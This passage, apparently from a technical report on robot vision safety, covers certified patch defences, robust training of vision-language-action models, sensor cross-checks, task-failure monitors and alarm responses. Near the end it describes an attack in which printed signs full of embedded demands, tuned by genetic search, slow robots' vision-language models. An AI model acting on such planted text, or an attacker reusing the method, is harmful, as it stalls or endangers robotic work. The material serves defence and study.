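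One type of defence classifies many small parts of the image separately and chooses the label with the most votes. For an image 224 pixels wide, the network classifies 224 vertical bands, each 19 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. If *screw* gets 150 votes and the next label 40, an attacker can switch at most 50 votes between them, so *screw* still wins by 100 to 90. In general, the lead must exceed twice the number of bands that the patch can touch. The method needs 224 passes through the network and is less accurate, because the network never receives the whole image.

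Another type covers up parts of the image. Suppose the sticker is at most 5 cm square, the largest in the illustrative requirement for the laptop cell. At 0.5 mm per pixel, it is 100 pixels wide in an image of 640 by 640 pixels. A grid of 6 by 6 overlapping masks, each 190 pixels square, is enough to ensure that at least one mask hides the whole sticker, wherever it is. (The sides of the sticker must line up with the image. At an angle of 45 degrees, it spans 141 pixels and needs larger masks.)

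The classifier runs once on each of the 36 masked copies, and the robot acts only if all the labels agree. In one copy, the mask completely covers the sticker. If the classifier labels that copy correctly, a unanimous label must be correct. The 36 passes take 0.18 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. The robot will stop more often on clean images, since a mask may hide the object. To recover the right label instead of stopping, the software can test pairs of masks in a second round. Checking all 630 pairs takes about three seconds.

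Applying this to the screw network is harder, because a mask over a screw always removes its box. The software could discard a box unless it appears in every copy whose mask doesn't touch it. A false screw caused by a sticker elsewhere on the laptop would then vanish in the copy that hides the sticker. But the same rule helps an attacker who wants the robot to miss a screw, since the sticker has to suppress the box in only one copy. To prevent missed screws, the software would have to accept a box that appears in any copy. A designer has to decide which error is worse, and for a screwdriver above a laptop that is probably the false screw.

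Research on smoothing and patch certificates has mostly used benchmark photographs. The laser-guided carrier is a rare example of a certified network on a real robot, but its certificate covers distance readings, not camera images. Ordinary augmentation is the only one of these methods documented for the institute's screw networks.

### Training vision-language-action models on harder data

To make vision-language-action models less sensitive, researchers have mostly used more varied training data and forms of adversarial training. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the camera position, lighting, background, instructions and other conditions in a simulated benchmark. The models performed worst when the camera position or the arm's starting position changed. Models trained on more diverse data were consistently more robust.

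Flips and colour changes can't imitate a moved camera, because near and far objects shift by different amounts in the image when the camera moves. A flipped image of a screw can keep the label "screw", but if a robot learns movements from flipped images, the movements must be mirrored too, and "the left bowl" must be changed to "the right bowl".

*RobustVLA* (2025) tested several models under 17 perturbations of the images, instructions, surroundings and movements. Disturbing the movements harmed performance most, and models made robust to visual changes were no better at handling the other kinds. Its training method searches for the most harmful noise in the movements, much as adversarial training searches for the most harmful pixel changes. It also trains the model to choose the same movement when the input changes but the task does not. Because there are many possible disturbances, the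 method tracks which ones do the most harm and uses those more often in training. The paper reports that on a real FR5 robot arm, with only 25 training demonstrations, the success rate was 65.6% above that of the standard model π0.

*PerturBot* (2026) trains a model on perturbed data so that it relies less on shortcuts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model succeeded in 42% of attempts. Adding one of three training components raised this to between 52% and 56%, and adding two raised it to between 64% and 68%. The stated margins of error, about 14 points, correspond to roughly 50 attempts per version. The gain from a single component could therefore be due to chance, but a rise from 42% to 68% is unlikely to be. None of these figures measures resistance to an optimised patch, so they don't show whether the training would protect against the attacks on the ROKAE and Aloha robots.

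Training a model to ignore one kind of change can also remove information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* reports that robustness to lighting can leave vision-language-action models blind to colour. A robot with that defect might handle changes in lighting but pick a wire of the wrong colour.

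## Checking with other sensors and responding to an alarm

Even a hardened network makes mistakes, and an error detector that uses the same image can miss them. A sticker that makes the network predict a screw where there is only bare casing may also produce normal confidence and internal features. A check based on another measurement, such as the force on the tool, doesn't depend on the image.

### What other measurements can reveal

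The simplest addition is a second viewpoint. Once the software has a screw's position in space, it can calculate where the screw should appear from another camera position. A reflection shifts across the casing when the camera moves, so a false screw caused by glare will usually appear in the wrong place or disappear. A second view may not expose a false screw caused by a printed pattern, because the pattern stays in place and the same network may make the same mistake from both positions.

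A depth camera can rule out large errors, such as a screw that appears to float 20 mm above the laptop. It is less useful for telling a screw from a picture of one, because a small screw head may differ in height from the casing by less than the camera can measure.

Torque on the screwdriver distinguishes a screw from bare casing, and ink doesn't affect it. A tight screw resists and then turns freely, while bare casing gives a different pattern. But the tool has to touch the laptop before it can measure torque, so it must approach gently. The load on the arm can also reveal a missed screw. For example, if lifting a 300-gram screen takes much more than 3 newtons, something is still holding it.

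Requiring the same prediction over several images removes brief errors, but a printed patch can cause an error that persists across them. The patch on the UR10e's card got past a two-second stability check.

Amazon uses touch to check vision in a robot that puts goods onto fabric shelves. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe how its cameras estimate the free space in a bin. If necessary, the robot then pushes the stored items aside with a metal plank and measures the gap through the plank's position and the force on it. If the gap is too narrow, the robot sends the new item back to a storage buffer. While it inserts an item, it compares the width of its gripper with the item's width to check whether the item is still between the jaws. People reviewed the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

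| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Attempt failed, item still in gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

About two-thirds of the 14,141 failed attempts ended harmlessly, with the item still in the gripper. That share includes attempts that the software abandoned for reasons other than a touch check, so it only approximates the detection rate of the touch checks.

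The checks work less well on thin or soft items. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and fell, and the sensors barely registered the contact. The jaws also flex slightly, so the robot can't reliably detect whether it has let go of an item 2 mm thick or less.

Touch also corrected a systematic error in the camera-based estimates of how much space the plank could create. From images alone, the software underestimated the space by an average of 36 mm, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. When it could also use measurements from an earlier stow in the same bin, the average error was close to zero, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm, so individual estimates remained unreliable.

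### Comparing the camera's view with the joint encoders

Encoders measure the angle of each joint in a robot arm. An attacker on the factory network could replace the encoder readings with a recording of a normal cycle while the arm follows a different path. An error detector that uses only encoder data would find nothing wrong.

Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025), in *ViSTR-GP*, use an overhead camera, which the robot's controller can't influence, to check the readings. Their system works as follows:

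1. A program cuts the arm out of each video frame and keeps its silhouette. A person has to mark the arm only once, in the first frame.
2. A compact formula converts the silhouette into six joint angles.
3. The software subtracts these angles from the encoder readings.
4. It compares the result with the difference it expects at that point in the cycle.

The last step uses the statistic

$$g_t = \frac{1}{\Omega_t}\,(r_t - m_t)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (r_t - m_t)$$

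Here $r_t$ lists the six differences at time $t$, and $m_t$ lists their expected values. $\Sigma$ describes how the differences vary together, and $\Omega_t$ scales this variation for the current moment. If the model is right, $g_t$ exceeds about 18.5 in only 0.5% of normal frames, so the system raises an alarm when $g_t$ is above that value.

The researchers fitted the model to ten normal cycles of a six-axis Yaskawa arm that assembles a model rocket. They then reprogrammed the arm so that its gripper ended up 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 5 cm too low, and replayed normal encoder readings to the system. ViSTR-GP raised alarms sooner and more often than three simpler versions. The researchers show the alarm delays only in a bar chart, but describe the alarms for deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 cm as frequent and almost immediate.

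This is surprisingly sensitive, given that the camera's angle estimates were typically off by 2.8 degrees. At 500 mm from a joint (an illustrative distance), that error corresponds to 24 mm, or 12 times the smallest deviation. The system can work only because much of the error repeats at the same point in every cycle and the software subtracts it. A robot that follows a new path for every laptop wouldn't have this advantage. The tests also didn't include a replay with an unchanged path, which would have shown whether the alarms came entirely from the lower gripper position or partly from small timing differences between the recorded and live cycles.

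A factory would also have to deal with false alarms before using the system. At a rate of 0.5% per frame, there would be about three false alarms in each 21-second cycle of 634 frames, so the software would have to wait for several suspicious frames before stopping the arm. Aftabi and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence over time could also shorten the delay.

ViSTR-GP detects falsified robot data, not adversarial images. If a sticker makes the vision network send the arm to the wrong place, the encoders and the overhead camera both correctly show the arm there. Because they agree, ViSTR-GP raises no alarm.

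### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors. In the earlier example with 100 wrong predictions a day, undetected errors would fall from five a day to one every four days.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a dirty window in front of both cameras. This cause makes both checks miss 1% of all errors. Each check misses another 4% for its own reasons, so the joint miss rate is about

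$$0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0116$$

or 1.2%. That is nearly five times the rate for independent checks. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause alone keeps the rate at 1%. Cleaning the window, or replacing one camera with a torque sensor, would do more.

Extra checks also add false alarms. If two checks each flag 5% of correct predictions independently, and either can raise the alarm, the combined false alarm rate is 9.75%.

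### Predicting failed picks in warehouses

The largest body of published evidence from working robots concerns Amazon's Robin, an arm that uses suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the chance that a planned pick will succeed. The evaluation covered more than 200 million packages. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), published a few months later, reports that the fleet had handled over 2 billion packages, at up to 6 million a day.

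The predictor combines many small decision trees. Its inputs include the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of suction cups in use and their alignment with the surface. The robot uses the predictor's scores to decide what to pick first, so a low score doesn't stop the robot as long as it has a better option.

The robots failed on 4,444 of 89,162 picks (5.0%) with hand-written ranking rules and on 3,427 of 90,127 (3.8%) with the predictor, a 23.7% reduction in the failure rate. In a larger test with over a million picks per method, the rate fell from 7.7% to 6.3%. The starting rates differ, so only comparisons within each test are meaningful. At 5 million picks a day, the first test's reduction of 1.2 percentage points would prevent about 59,000 failures daily.

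These gains came from a fairly weak score, with an AUROC of 0.76 on picks near the centre of a package. A neural network that used only a colour image of the package reached just 0.57. Networks that also received depth and details of the pick weren't significantly better than the trees, so the image-only network's main problem was probably a lack of information.

The predictor couldn't account for worn suction cups, which caused a sizeable share of the failures. Li and colleagues plan to use the predictor to find faulty hardware, since an arm that fails much more often than predicted probably needs maintenance.

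Hudson and colleagues tested a similar predictor on the stowing robot. The average rate rose from 307.6 to 326 items an hour, or 6%, though they report about 7%. To collect training data, they let the robot take greater risks than usual in up to 5% of attempts, because the predictor would otherwise have had few examples of actions the robot normally avoids. The designer of a screw-removing robot faces the same problem and could let the arm try a few rejected screws at low force.

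Neither Amazon study tested attacks. Many of the failures had physical causes, such as a lost grip, so the figures don't measure how often a vision network was wrong.

### Monitoring the task instead of the label

A robot can recognise every object correctly and still fail at its task. A task-level monitor checks for signs of such failures. It also suits vision-language-action models, whose output has no label to verify.

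In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with two parts. One scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other predicts how the robot's next planned movements will change the image's features, and scores the predicted result before the robot moves. Either part can raise an alarm. The table shows one set of simulated runs for two vision-language-action models, with the number of failures both parts would be expected to miss if their misses were independent.

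| Model | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Failures missed by both parts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) | 13 | 6.8 |
| π0 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 90 (3%) | 9 | 3.9 |

Both parts missed the same failure about twice as often as they would have by chance. This is unsurprising, since they use the same camera images and internal features.

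When the detector caught a failure, its alarm came before the failure began by an average of 8.1% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0, averaged over several threshold settings. In a 535-step run, that is about 43 steps for OpenVLA and 24 for π0. These times are approximate because a language model estimated when each failure began.

Warning time alone can also be misleading. Diff-DAgger, a rival method, gave the earliest warnings for π0 and caught 99% of failures, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 93% of successful runs as failures.

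Liu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real two-armed robot, with 40 runs for each of three tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. It was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The software recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so the trial doesn't show whether stopping it would have prevented the failures. In simulation, the monitor's balanced accuracy was only 0.68 on tasks it wasn't trained on.

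Engineers can give a recording of a finished attempt to a general vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on this task, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Five models built to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

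The judges did well when success was visible in an object's movement, but none scored above 0.60 when it depended on contact, as in assembly. They also tended to label unclear cases as successes, and longer reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best judge by just over 2 percentage points. In a laptop cell, such a judge might detect a screw still in its hole after an attempt to remove it, but a torque sensor is better for checking whether the screwdriver has engaged.

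### Responses in order of cost

The easiest response to an alarm is to take another image from a different angle or under different light, because a second image with the same angle and light often leads to the same wrong answer.

Suppose a robot takes a second look after every alarm from the error detector that raises 590 alarms a day, 95 of them real. The second look takes 2 seconds, clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones (illustrative values). This uses about 20 minutes of robot time a day and leaves 189 alarms, 90 of them real. But undetected errors rise from 5 to about 10 a day, because the second look clears some real alarms.

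If the prediction is still uncertain, the robot can skip the item. When the stowing robot fails but keeps hold of an item, the cycle takes 18 to 20 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 14 when it succeeds. Robin can leave a difficult package until it has removed the ones around it, which may make the pick easier. The laptop robot can leave an uncertain screw until last, but it must not lift the screen until it has resolved the uncertainty.

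Asking a person takes longer, especially if nobody is nearby. The person needs the full image as well as the close-up of the predicted box, because the close-up may leave out a sticker beside the box. People who deal mostly with false alarms may start to approve everything, so it helps to filter the alarms with a second look first. Anyone who has to reach into the cell must first isolate the arm's energy supply.

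Slowing down makes sense when the whole scene is in doubt, for example after a lamp has failed. It delays every movement until someone finds the cause, but it leaves more time to react. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, an alarm takes 0.1 seconds to reach the controller, and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². It travels 50 mm before braking and another 50 mm before stopping. At half the speed, the total falls from 100 mm to 37.5 mm, and the arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

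A protective stop halts the arm to protect people or equipment, but keeps the program's state so that work can resume. It also idles the whole cell, which is too disruptive a response to one doubtful label. A protective stop is justified if the arm leaves its expected path or pushes harder than it should.

Sometimes continuing is better than any of these responses. In 4.8% of attempts, the stowing robot does not fully open the elastic bands in front of a bin. Even when it detects this, it tries to insert the item, because 60% of such attempts succeed and trying adds only 1 to 4 seconds. However, these attempts account for 19% of all drops, which means that about 15% of them end in a drop, compared with about 3% of other attempts. Hudson and colleagues write that the robot will have to behave differently as the system grows, and they are developing a model to decide when it should give up.

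### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is safe only if nothing bad can happen while the arm stands still. If the arm has pinned someone against a frame, stopping may keep them trapped. A suction gripper drops its load if the stop cuts off the vacuum. If the laptop robot stops halfway through lifting a screen, the screen may hang from its cable.

Engineers need to choose how the arm responds to an alarm at each stage of the task. Before contact, the arm can stop or back away. While it carries something, it should keep its grip and lower the load. If it is already pressing on an object, it should reduce the force before it retreats.

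The robot still needs separate safety functions to protect people, because these responses depend on an alarm, and ReAP missed 15% to 17% of failures in the simulated runs. A safety-rated laser scanner stops the arm for anything in its zone, and neither the scanner nor limits on force and speed need a label from the vision system. An alarm from the vision system may trigger an additional stop, but it must never cancel or delay one from the scanner.

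### Attacks that cause alarms or delay

An attacker may only want to halt production, and an error detector can make this easier. If the cell stops whenever the detector flags an image, a sticker that merely looks unlike the training images may be enough to stop it.

An attacker can also disrupt a robot by delaying it. In July 2026, researchers at Michigan Technological University showed that a printed sign can slow down robots that use vision-language models to reason about a scene. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* explains that these models process any text in the camera image along with the rest of the scene. The signs combined several demands, such as a physics problem, a moral dilemma and a request for pseudocode. This made the model produce a much longer answer, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

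Random paragraphs had almost no effect, so the researchers used a genetic search to find combinations that worked. Waiting for thousands of complete answers would have taken too long, but the first few dozen words were enough to predict whether an answer would become very long. They therefore ran the full test only on the most promising signs.

The model that slowed the most took nearly seven times as long as normal, and it was closely related to the one used to design the signs. Two less closely related models took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. The researchers also printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it in front of a small robot's camera. One model took almost five times as long as usual, and the others took about twice as long. The robot stood still, so the test showed a delay but not an accident.

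These signs wouldn't slow down an object detector such as YOLO much, because it does nearly the same amount of computation for every image, but they could slow down a vision-language model that checks the detector's results. Other checks with a variable running time have a similar weakness. If a system runs a slow check only when a fast one rejects an image, an attacker can try to make the fast one reject every image.

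Help Net Security describes a simple defence that limits the length of the answer, sets a hard time limit and switches to a basic fallback when the model exceeds it. If the robot accepts the prediction when time runs out, an attacker can bypass the check by causing a delay. The same delay would halt production if the fallback were to stop the whole cell. Skipping the item avoids both outcomes.

Limiting repeated looks also helps. If the robot sends a laptop to a manual bench after two failed looks, a sticker on that laptop wastes a few seconds of robot time. If each alarm caused a ten-minute stop, six stickers would stop work for an hour. Staff might also respond to frequent stops by switching off the error detector, which would leave the cell open to an attack intended to cause damage.

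Skipping doesn't help when the disturbance stays in view, such as a sign on the wall, because every laptop then triggers an alarm. The software can detect this from runs of alarms. With a normal alarm rate of 5.9% and 10,000 independent picks a day, five alarms in a row would happen by chance about once in 140 days. After such a run, the robot should alert someone to inspect the camera and its surroundings before it rejects any more laptops.
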